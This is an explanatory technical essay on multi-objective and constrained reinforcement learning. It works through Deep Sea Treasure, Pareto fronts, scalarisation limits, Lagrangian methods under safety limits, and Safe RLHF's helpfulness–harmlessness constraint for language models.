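Deep Sea Treasure is a small game that researchers use to test agents with more than one objective. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid ten cells wide and eleven deep. It moves one cell at a time, and the episode ends when it reaches one of the treasures on the sea floor. The two objectives are to get a valuable treasure and to keep the trip short, and they conflict because the more valuable treasures are further away.

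Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, describe the original version from 2011. The submarine can reach only 60 of the 110 cells, and nothing in the game is random. These are the ten treasures and the fewest steps to each:

| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |

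Cassimon and colleagues call the game a toy problem, but *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) still describes it as a standard benchmark. The game is small enough that we can work out the right answers by hand and see which ones a method misses.

### Vector rewards and the Pareto front

A vector reward has one number for each objective. In this game, an ordinary move earns (0, −1), meaning no treasure and one step of time, and the move that reaches the treasure worth 50 earns (50, −1). Adding these rewards without discounting gives the return, which is (50, −14) for the shortest route to that treasure.

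One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A submarine that takes 16 steps to reach the treasure worth 50 returns (50, −16), so the 14-step route, which returns (50, −14), dominates it. Neither (50, −14) nor (74, −17) dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Among deterministic policies, the front here has ten points, one for the shortest trip to each treasure.

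The usual way to choose among them is linear scalarisation, which scores each policy by a weighted sum of its returns. If the owner charges $c$ units of treasure for each step, the score is

$$\text{treasure} - c \times \text{steps}.$$

This is easy to turn into a scalar reward in which the agent loses $c$ on every move and gains the treasure's value at the end.

Suppose the owner wants the submarine to fetch the treasure worth 50. For it to score higher than the treasure worth 124, which takes five more steps, the penalty per step must be more than $74/5 = 14.8$. But for it to score higher than the nearest treasure, which is worth 1 and takes 13 fewer steps, the penalty must be less than $49/13$, or about 3.8. No penalty meets both conditions, and none makes any of the other seven treasures between the two extremes score highest either. The submarine goes for 124 if the penalty is below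 about 6.83 and for 1 if it is above, so raising the penalty from 6.8 to 6.9 shortens the trip from 19 steps to one.

A convex coverage set is a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every weighting of the objectives. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that this set has only two policies for the original game. This is because the front, plotted as treasure against time, dips below the straight line between its two ends, and a weighted sum can select only points that bulge outwards.

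The shape of the front depends on the treasure values. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a version in which the treasures are worth 0.7, 8.2, 11.5 and so on up to 23.7. These values rise quickly at first and then level off, so weighted sums can in principle find all ten treasures. Cassimon and colleagues made a harder version with fuel as a third objective. Its front has 25 useful points, and weighted sums miss 9 of them.

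In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008), Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues pointed out this limitation and argued that a learning system should produce a set of policies that approximates the whole Pareto front.

### Average returns and single episodes

Whether the missing policies matter depends on what the user does with the returns. Suppose a drone serves two villages and makes one trip a day. Policy A delivers 10 parcels to the first village, for a return of (10, 0). Policy B visits both villages but, because of the detour, delivers only 4 parcels to each, for a return of (4, 4). Policy C delivers 10 parcels to the second village, for a return of (0, 10).

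If the first village has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the three policies score $10w$, 4 and $10(1-w)$. The larger of $10w$ and $10(1-w)$ is at least 5, so B, which scores 4, never scores highest.

The operator could also toss a coin each morning to choose between A and C. Each village then gets 5 parcels a day on average, which is better for both than B, but every day one of the villages gets nothing. The villagers may care only about the average if the parcels contain books, but B is the better policy if they contain bread that goes stale by evening.

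These are two different ways to apply a utility function $u$, which turns a vector of returns into a single number. One takes the utility of the average returns, and the other takes the average utility of each episode's returns:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big],$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ is the vector of returns from one episode. The literature calls the first the scalarised expected return and the second the expected scalarised return. If $u$ is a weighted sum, they are equal. For other utilities they can disagree, as they do here when $u$ is the number of parcels that the worse-off village receives:

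| Policy | Average parcels | Utility of the averages | Average utility of each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 and 5 | 5 | 0 |

Cassimon and colleagues give traffic lights as a case for the utility of averages, because the same policy runs many times and has to do well consistently. Their example for single episodes is a search for a neural network design, which runs once and needs only one good result. But repetition does not always make averages the right choice, because a hospital may use the same treatment policy thousands of times while each patient experiences only one outcome.

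The same question arises in Deep Sea Treasure. A submarine that goes for the treasure worth 124 with probability 13/18, and otherwise for the one worth 1, averages 14 steps and a treasure value of about 90. That average is much higher than the 50 it would get from the treasure that is always 14 steps away, but an owner who gets only one dive may still prefer the certain 50.

A weighted sum does not reliably produce the coin toss either. With equal weights, A and C each score 5, and so does every mixture of them. The even mixture is therefore optimal, but so is always choosing A, and the second village may never get a parcel. If the weights differ slightly, only A or only C is optimal. As the first section showed, no Markov reward can make a randomised policy the only optimal one.

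Single-episode utility is easier to turn into a reward. The designer can reward the drone at the end of each day based on how many parcels the worse-off village received, which is 4 for B and 0 for A or C. If the drone makes several trips a day, the best next trip depends on what each village has already received, so the state must record the deliveries so far. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe the general version, in which a program outside the agent adds up the returns on each objective and gives the agent no reward until the end of the episode. This delay makes it harder to learn which earlier actions helped.

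### Markov rewards and weighted sums

A Markov reward does not have to be a weighted sum of the objectives. The submarine's owner could give a reward of 1 for reaching the treasure worth 50 and 0 for everything else, with some discounting to keep the trip short. But she would have to know in advance which treasure she wants, and she would usually prefer to state how she values treasure and time and let the agent work out the best trip.

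Skalse and Abate consider rankings of policies that depend only on the expected return for each objective, with the same discount for all objectives. They prove that if a Markov reward reproduces such a ranking, then some weighted sum of the objectives' rewards does too.

The proof uses the visit counts from the first section. A policy's return on each objective is linear in its visit counts, and so is its return under the proposed reward. If two policies have the same return on every objective, they tie in the ranking, so they must also have equal returns under the proposed reward. A standard result in linear algebra then implies that the return under the proposed reward is a weighted sum of the returns on the objectives, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking.

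One consequence is that no Markov reward reproduces the max-min objective, which ranks policies by their lowest expected return on any objective. The exception is when the same objective has the lowest return, or ties for it, under every policy, so that only that objective matters. In the drone example, max-min scores both A and C 0, so any reward that reproduces the ranking must give them equal returns. The coin toss between them would then have the same return, but max-min scores it 5. Skalse and Abate prove similar results for safety limits and strict priorities, which the next section covers.

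Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group. Harsanyi assumed that the preferences of each member and of the group obey the axioms of expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. He showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, the objectives take the place of the members. Their theorem does not follow directly from Harsanyi's, because his requires a finite set of outcomes and every possible lottery over them. An agent may have infinitely many possible trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

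A defender of weighted sums can use Harsanyi's theorem to argue that rankings like max-min are irrational because they break the independence axiom. Max-min is indifferent between A and C, so by independence a coin toss between them should be no better than A. The operator might answer that the coin toss gives both villages a fair share, and that an axiom that leaves this out is wrong for her problem. The theorems do not settle this disagreement.

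The theorem is about ranking all policies. Skalse and Abate leave for future work the question of how badly an agent would do if a designer approximated max-min with a weighted sum.

For utilities of the average returns, they suggest a method that does without a fixed reward. If $U(J_1, \dots, J_k)$ is a smooth function of the expected returns, then

$$\nabla U = \sum_i \frac{\partial U}{\partial J_i}\, \nabla J_i.$$

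Each update is the same as for a weighted sum, except that the algorithm recomputes the weights $\partial U / \partial J_i$ as the returns change. With a smoothed version of max-min, the village with the lower return gets more weight, so the drone moves towards an even split. But the algorithm needs a good estimate of every objective's return at each update, because errors in those estimates change the weights. They have not tested this method.

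### Chebyshev scalarisation

Another option is to score each policy by how far it falls short of an ideal. Chebyshev scalarisation takes a target $z_i$ for each objective, slightly better than the best value the agent has found for that objective alone. It then picks the policy with the smallest value of

$$\max_i\; w_i\, |J_i - z_i|,$$

which is the largest weighted shortfall. If we leave out the small margin, the drone's target is (10, 10). With weights of one half, A and C score 5 and B scores 3, so this method selects B over A and C. (The coin toss would do better still, at 2.5, if only the averages counted.)

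It also works on paper for the submarine. The target is a treasure of 124 in a single step. Suppose an extra step counts five times as much as a missing unit of treasure:

| Treasure | Missing treasure | 5 × extra steps | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 50 | 74 | 65 | 74 |
| 74 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| 124 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The treasure worth 50 has the smallest score (the six less valuable treasures all score above 100). With other weights, the method can select any point on the front, whatever the front's shape.

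This is hard for an agent to learn step by step. Ordinary Q-learning can ignore past rewards because they add the same amount to the total for every remaining option. With the largest shortfall, past rewards can change which option is best. A common version of the method stores a Q-value for each objective, which covers only future rewards, and applies the Chebyshev formula to those values.

Suppose the submarine sets out for the treasure worth 50 by moving seven cells to the right. The treasures worth 50, 74 and 124 are now 7, 10 and 12 steps away. The seven steps taken no longer count, so the treasures' scores become 74, 50 and 55, and the submarine changes course for the treasure worth 74, which has the lowest score. After five more steps, one to the right and four down, that treasure is 5 steps away and the one worth 124 is 7 steps away. Their scores are now 50 and 30, so the submarine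 changes course again. It reaches the treasure worth 124 after 19 steps in total, an outcome that a weighted sum could have found. Including the time already spent in the state would prevent this, but it would make the state space larger.

### Learning a set of policies

The owner may not know what trade-off she wants until she sees the options. Multi-policy methods learn a set of policies so that she can choose one later. They either run an ordinary algorithm many times with different weights (outer-loop methods) or learn all the policies in one run (inner-loop methods).

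Pareto Q-learning is an inner-loop method. For each state and action, it stores a set of vectors, one for each trade-off still achievable after that action. To update the set, it takes the vectors from the next state, removes any that another vector dominates, discounts the rest and adds the immediate reward to each. In the cell just above the treasure worth 50, for example, moving down gives the single vector (50, −1), while moving right keeps the two deeper treasures available. To carry out a chosen trade-off, the agent tracks the corresponding vector from state to state.

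In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (multi-objective reinforcement learning), Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared this method with Q-learning under linear and Chebyshev scalarisation, using the original treasures and $\gamma = 0.9$. They ran each scalarised version with 11 weightings, for 400,000 steps per weighting, and averaged the results over ten trials. Hypervolume measures the area between the solutions found and a fixed bad outcome, so higher is better.

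| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scalarisation | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev scalarisation | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front, according to the study | 10 | 801.84 |

Linear scalarisation found only the nearest and furthest treasures, as expected from the geometry. More weightings or longer training would not have helped, because with this discount the other treasures still lie below the line between those two. The Chebyshev version usually found just one more. Both versions also found some solutions during training and then lost them. Shah and Jeewa suggest that scalarisation may favour certain regions of the solution space. For the Chebyshev version, changes of course like the submarine's may also contribute.

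Pareto Q-learning found the complete Pareto front, although Shah and Jeewa count the treasure worth 24 as the one solution it missed. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the treasure worth 16 dominates that treasure because it has a higher discounted value and takes fewer steps to reach. The treasure worth 16 takes 9 steps and has a discounted value of $16 \times 0.9^8$, or about 6.89, while the treasure worth 24 takes 13 steps and has a discounted value of $24 \times 0.9^{12}$, or about 6.78.

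The hypervolume scores show little of the difference between the methods. Linear scalarisation reached 97% of the best possible score with only two solutions. This is because hypervolume is measured from a fixed bad outcome, here with a time score of −50, and most of the area lies between that score and the worst time any solution takes.

Pareto Q-learning was also faster here. It settled after about 60,000 steps in a single run, while the scalarised versions took about 150,000 for each weighting. But it did not scale to the study's other test, Four-Room, in which an agent collects three kinds of shapes in a much larger environment, because there were too many state-action pairs to store a set of vectors for each. Linear scalarisation did better than Chebyshev in that test, with a hypervolume of 71 against 49. It also found more solutions, though the text and the results table give different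 counts for both methods. The true front is unknown, so it is unclear how much either method missed.

Random transitions make the sets grow faster. If an action can lead to either of two states, and each has ten possible trade-offs, the agent must consider up to 100 combinations. Even checking the results can take a lot of computation. Cassimon and colleagues needed 33 hours on 28 processors to compute the front of their three-objective game by exhaustive search.

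A neural network can make storing the sets unnecessary. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) trains one network that takes the desired returns as input and chooses actions to match them. It recovered all ten points in Deep Sea Treasure, while one comparison method found only the two extremes.

The number of policies the user needs depends on what she might want. If her utility is certain to be a weighted sum, she needs only the convex coverage set, which has two policies in the original game. The same two are enough if she cares only about averages and will accept a random choice between them, since mixing them gives every average on the outer edge of the front. If the result of each dive matters by itself, she also needs the other eight. Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues, in *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, recommend choosing the kind of solution based on what is known about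 the user's utility.

### Is a scalar reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that an agent could develop all the abilities we associate with intelligence by maximising reward in a rich environment. In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. Their reward is a scalar, which they write "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They regard methods for several objectives as special-case solutions that may not generalise.

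Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that no weighted sum of objectives can select the solutions in the concave parts of a Pareto front. They also argue that methods for vector rewards, not scalar ones, are more general, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. Using a scalar method for several objectives requires combining them into one number, which loses information.

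The sagging front is an objection to weighted sums, not to every scalar reward. A designer can reward one particular treasure, or give a reward at the end equal to the utility of the whole episode. The best argument for Silver and his colleagues' position is the one from the previous section, that an agent has to act and its choices will look like a ranking. Roijers and colleagues, who favour multi-objective methods, agree that the user's utility for a policy is ultimately a single number. Sutton went further, according to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, and said after a talk of theirs in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

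But even if each policy can be scored with a single number, there may be no reward for each step that ranks the policies the same way. For example, no Markov reward reproduces the ranking we get by scoring each policy by the smaller of its two average returns. Roijers and colleagues make the more practical point that it may be impossible or undesirable to reduce the objectives to one at the time the agent has to learn.

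The strongest argument for vector rewards is that preferences change. Suppose an agent controlling a submarine was trained on a reward of treasure minus 2 per step, and its owner then decides to subtract 10 per step instead. The agent received only the combined number, so it cannot separate treasure from time in each return. It has to collect new rewards and learn again, although it may be able to reuse what it learned about how the submarine moves. An agent that learned about each objective separately can switch to the new weighting immediately.

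A supporter of scalar rewards could include the current step penalty in the state and train the agent with many different penalties. The reward would still be one number per step, and the agent would learn to adjust to each penalty. But something outside the agent would have to track treasure and time separately to compute that number, so the vector reward would still exist, hidden from the agent.

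Both sides can also draw on biology. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, and that no known signal in the brain acts as a single reward for all of them. They accept that evolution has a single objective, reproductive fitness, and still produced animals with many drives. This supports Silver and colleagues' claim that complex motives can arise from a simple objective. Vamplew and colleagues answer that an artificial agent would have to change its own internal structure to develop such drives, and that building them in is more practical. They also agree that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation.

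The two papers disagree more about what developers should build than about what is possible. Vamplew and colleagues worry that an agent with a single simple goal would pursue it at the expense of everything else, and want safety to be a separate objective that people can inspect and adjust. They acknowledge that this would not guarantee control over an agent more intelligent than its overseers. Multi-objective methods also usually need more computation, and Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley say less than 1% of reinforcement learning research has gone into them, so the software is less developed.

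### Objectives with different discount rates

One biological argument, made by Vamplew and colleagues, is that a single reward signal cannot combine pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. Pitis (2023) proves a precise result of this kind for objectives with different discount factors in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*.

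His example is a procrastinator who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because future play means little to him. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. He values a plan by adding the discounted totals for the two objectives:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 + 0.27 + … = 3.00 |
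| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But he faces the same choice with the same values each day, so he plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

There is also no Markov reward that makes the best plan, "play once, then always work", the only optimal one. The situation is the same every day, so there is only one state. A reward could make this plan optimal only by making work and play equally good, and then every plan would be optimal.

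The general proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which requires the combined value to be a weighted sum, $w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2$. Suppose two plans differ by $\Delta$ on the first objective and are equal on the second, so their combined values differ by $w_1 \Delta$. If we add the same first step to the start of both plans, their difference on the first objective becomes $\gamma_1 \Delta$, and their combined difference becomes $w_1 \gamma_1 \Delta$. But if the combined preferences have a Markov reward with discount $\gamma$, the combined difference must become $\gamma w_1 \Delta$, so $\gamma = \gamma_1$. The same argument with two plans that differ only on the second objective gives $\gamma = \gamma_2$, so the two discount factors must be equal.

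Bowling and colleagues' version of the reward hypothesis, which lets the discount vary from step to step, does not avoid this problem, because both objectives must still share one discount at each step. If the objectives already share their discounts, a weighted sum works.

To fix this, Pitis lets the weights change with time. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. The procrastinator starts with a weight of 1 for both play and work. On the first day, playing gains 0.5 and delaying work by a day loses 0.3, so he plays. On the second day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing would now gain $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and lose $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, so he works. The weight of play keeps falling faster than the weight of work, so he never plays again.

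The changing weights make the reward depend on history. Adding one number per objective to the state, to track how far that objective's weight has shrunk, is enough to account for this without storing the full history. The designer also has to choose a discount for the combined objective, which Pitis treats as an ethical choice that does not follow from the mathematics.

A more serious problem is that the first day's preferences determine everything that follows. The procrastinator will work for the rest of his life because of how he felt on that day. This is worse if the agent serves several generations, since the first generation's preferences would bind all the others. Pitis therefore proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent gradually reduces the influence of the old weights and mixes in current ones.

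He tests this on a procrastinator whose tastes change over the first ten days, until the procrastinator values play only as an occasional break, at most once every ten days. If the old weights keep 90% of their influence at each step, the best plan is to play once, work for 14 days, and then play every tenth day. By the first day's standards, this plan is worth 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.2. If the agent ignores the old weights completely, it plays for the first five days and the value falls to 2.635.

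## Speed under a safety limit: constraints and strict priorities

A hospital robot carries medicine along a corridor. On each trip it drives either fast or slowly. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 for the danger to people in the corridor. Driving slowly earns no reward and incurs no cost. The ward manager wants the robot to drive fast as often as possible, but the average cost per trip may not exceed 0.3.

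If the robot drives fast with probability $p$, its average reward and average cost are both $p$, so the best policy is to drive fast on 30% of trips. Suppose the manager tries to get this policy with a scalar reward of speed minus $\lambda$ times cost. A fast trip then earns $1-\lambda$ and a slow one earns 0:

| $\lambda$ | Average reward | Optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $0.1p$ | Always fast |
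| 1 | 0 | All of them |
| 1.1 | $-0.1p$ | Always slow |

The policy she wants is optimal only at $\lambda = 1$, where driving fast every time is also optimal. Switching to another Markov reward doesn't solve this problem, because no Markov reward can make a randomised policy the only optimal one (see the first section).

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP with one or more added cost functions, each with a limit. With a single cost, the task is to find

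$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ is the expected total or average cost, and $d$ is the limit. Both are linear in the visit counts from the first section, so the limit cuts the polytope of possible counts with a flat plane. New corners appear where the plane crosses an edge between two deterministic policies, which is why the best policy may be a mixture of two. If the transitions are known, a linear programme finds it.

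Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example in which the best policy also depends on where the agent starts. If the agent starts on the right, it earns 1 under both the main reward and a safety reward. If it starts on the left, it can stay there and earn nothing, or move right and earn 1 under the main reward and −1 under the safety reward. Only the first step counts, and the average safety reward must be at least 0. If 80% of runs start on the left, the agent can move right in at most a quarter of those runs. If 60% start there, it can move right in up to two thirds of them.

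In an ordinary MDP, some policy is optimal from every starting state. Under a limit on the average, safe situations can offset risky ones. A language model that receives more harmless questions could meet the same limit while giving worse answers to the dangerous ones.

### How a limit breaks the independence axiom

The manager prefers "always slow" to "always fast" because "always fast" breaks the limit. By the independence axiom, her preference should not change if we mix each policy with the same third option. Suppose we replace each policy with "always slow" with a probability of 70%. The first mixture is still "always slow". The second drives fast 30% of the time, which meets the limit and is faster, so she now prefers the second, contrary to the axiom.

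Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal and show that limits can also break the continuity axiom. The manager ranks "fast 30% of the time" first, "always slow" second and "always fast" third. Continuity requires some mixture of the first and third policies to be exactly as good as the second. No mixture is, because any that includes "always fast" breaks the limit and is worse than "always slow", while the first policy alone is better than "always slow".

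Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can rank all policies so that those over the safety limit are ordered by safety and the rest by speed. The only exceptions are when the limit makes no difference, such as when every policy meets it.

These conflicts arise because the limit applies to an average. If the manager instead wants at most three fast trips in each ten-trip day, she can score each day by its number of fast trips if there are three or fewer, and give it −100 otherwise. Ranking policies by their expected score obeys independence and continuity. The state must then include the number of fast trips the robot has made that day. The two limits can lead to quite different behaviour, since a robot that drives fast with 30% probability on each trip makes more than three fast trips on about 35% of days.

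### The Lagrangian method

The standard way to train an agent under a limit is to let the price $\lambda$ adjust itself. The Lagrangian combines the return and the limit,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

and $\lambda \ge 0$ is called the multiplier. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
2. Measure the policy's average cost.
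3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{average cost} - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

Costs above the limit raise the price of cost, and costs below it lower the price.

For the robot, the largest value of the Lagrangian is $1 - 0.7\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 1 and $0.3\lambda$ when it is above. This maximum is smallest at $\lambda = 1$, where it equals 0.3, the speed of the best permitted policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that this minimum equals the best permitted policy's value in constrained MDPs generally. The right multiplier therefore gives the highest permitted speed, but at that multiplier all of the robot's policies have the same Lagrangian value.

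Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move with probability one third, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only playing the same way leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

### Why the policy and the multiplier oscillate

Suppose $\eta = 0.1$, the multiplier starts at 0.995, and the robot finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round. A round of fast driving raises the multiplier by $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$, and a round of slow driving lowers it by $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$:

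| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | 0.995 | 1.065 | 1.035 | 1.005 | 0.975 | 1.045 | 1.015 | 0.985 | 1.055 | 1.025 |
| Policy | Fast | Slow | Slow | Slow | Fast | Slow | Slow | Fast | Slow | Slow |

In round 11 the multiplier is back at 0.995 and the cycle repeats. The robot drives fast in three rounds out of ten, so its average over the cycle is exactly right. But a developer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets a robot that always drives fast or always drives slowly.

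Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. If some policy meets the limits with room to spare, and the agent keeps updating the multiplier while it acts, the agent's long-run average costs meet the limits with probability 1. With one limit, its average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ is the largest gap between a single step's cost and the limit. For the robot, this bound is $0.1 \times 0.7^2 / 2$, or about 0.025. The theorem does not guarantee that any single policy along the way is good.

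Real training changes the policy gradually, which adds a delay. In one simulation, the multiplier crossed the critical value after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, and the agent broke the limit for longer than it would have if the policy had switched immediately.

According to Szepesvári, nearly all papers that update the policy and the multiplier at different speeds make the multiplier the slower one, as in the table. He argues that the policy should be slower instead, because only the slower variable settles. If the multiplier moves much faster, it rises sharply whenever the robot drives fast more than 30% of the time and falls sharply whenever the robot does so less often, which pushes the policy towards 30%. In his simulation of a choice between two actions, the policy converged this way, though slowly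 and with some oscillation. He had not seen a complete analysis of the approach.

### Averaging policies or adding the multiplier to the state

One remedy is to save the policy from every round and choose among them at random. The robot then chooses "fast" 30% of the time. With several states, the agent has to keep the chosen policy for the whole run, because averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state does not average how often they visit each state. For neural networks, this means storing many models, since averaging two networks' parameters does not average their behaviour.

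Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead add the multiplier $\lambda$ to the state and train one policy to learn the best behaviour for each value of $\lambda$. After training, the agent continues to update $\lambda$ from the costs it incurs. The multiplier therefore records how far the agent is over or under its budget, and the robot drives fast whenever it has enough unused budget. As with the same-direction task, adding information to the state makes an ordinary reward sufficient.

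In a test of this method, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. But the guarantee covers only long-run averages, so the agent may break a limit for a while early on.

A state that tracks how much of the budget has been used can also support stricter limits. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) compares its method with one from 2022 that gives a reward of minus infinity once the budget runs out, to make violations almost impossible. The 2026 method gives each budget level a potential and penalises the agent by the change in potential at each step. These penalties stay bounded, and their terms cancel in pairs, as in potential-based shaping. They still change which policy is best, because the final budget level depends on the agent's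 choices.

A KL penalty can remove the tie altogether. Suppose the reference policy drives fast half the time and the penalty has strength $\beta = 0.1$. By the formula for the optimum in the third section, the robot then drives fast with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 1)/0.1}}.$$

This equals 0.3 when $\lambda$ is about 1.085, and the update used in the table settles there. A weaker penalty makes $p$ change more abruptly with $\lambda$, so the steps must be smaller to avoid oscillation.

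### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models trained on human feedback. The two goals were helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, a model that refuses to answer is harmless but unhelpful. Annotators ranked pairs of responses separately on each goal. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations.

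The team trained a reward model, $R$, on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, $C$, on the harm rankings. The cost model gives the more harmful of two responses a higher cost. Comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit them equally well, and a limit of 0 would be arbitrary. The safety labels fix the zero point, because training also pushes the cost of unsafe responses above 0 and the cost of safe ones below 0.

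Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. But the average can be low even when some responses are serious failures. If 90% of responses have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of +10, the average is −3.5, which would meet even their strictest limit of −3.

Their multiplier update is

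$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\text{average cost} - \text{limit}),$$

which changes $\lambda$ by a percentage and keeps it positive. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and $\lambda = 1$, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises $\lambda$ to about 1.08. The policy trains on a weighted average of the two scores, $(R - \lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$, with a KL penalty towards the model from before that round.

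The team trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds. From the second round on, they added prompts that had successfully provoked harmful answers. On a safety-focused evaluation set, the share of responses that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual scale, these gains correspond to beating the original model about 89% and 80% of the time. The new data and prompts probably account for part of the improvement, so these figures do not measure the effect of the constraint alone.

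A more direct test compared the first round with training on $R - \nu C$ for seven fixed weights $\nu$ between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

This result is somewhat surprising because, if the multiplier settles, the final policy should also be optimal for a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value, and with a KL penalty that optimum is unique. Perhaps the best weight lay between the seven tested, or changing the weight during training helped the model learn. The safest conclusion is that the automatic adjustment found a good balance without a search over weights.

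The safety limit still needed tuning, and the team changed it from 0 in the first round to −3 in the next two. The limit also applies to an estimated cost, and in the last two rounds the cost model was wrong about whether a response was safe for about 15% of test responses. Annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53%) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.65%).

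### Constrained alignment in 2025 and 2026

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF provides no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. Sampling error alone can make an unsafe policy look safe. If the hospital robot drives fast on 27 of 100 test trips, its measured average cost is 0.27, below the limit of 0.3, but a rough 95% upper bound on the true average is 0.34. After 1,000 trips with the same share of fast ones, the bound falls to 0.293. Meeting the limit with high confidence therefore requires either more testing or a policy that stays further below it.

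Safe RLHF also covers only single responses, while people often hold long conversations with a model. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the interaction as a constrained MDP with no fixed end. Its two algorithms use human comparisons directly instead of fitting reward and cost models. The paper proves that both algorithms converge to the best permitted policy, at a rate polynomial in the number of updates, the length of the interactions and the number of questions people are asked.

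Methods of this kind can estimate how to improve a policy by making small random changes to it and asking people to compare the results. Each altered policy has to run, and some may be unsafe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy used during training, including the altered ones, to meet the limits, and proves that its algorithm achieves this with high probability. By contrast, the robot in the oscillation table broke its limit in three rounds out of ten. Such violations may be harmless in a simulator, but they matter if real people see the responses.

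The paper builds on interior-point methods, which approach a limit from the permitted side. A common version adds a term that falls towards minus infinity at the limit. For the robot, one could maximise

$$p + \mu \log(0.3 - p),$$

where $\mu$ is a small positive number. The maximum is at $p = 0.3 - \mu$, so $\mu = 0.05$ gives a robot that drives fast 25% of the time. Reducing $\mu$ brings it closer to 30% without ever crossing the limit. Unlike a fixed price on cost, this objective has a single best policy. But the robot has to start from a policy that is already safe, and it gives up some speed for the margin.

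### Strict priorities

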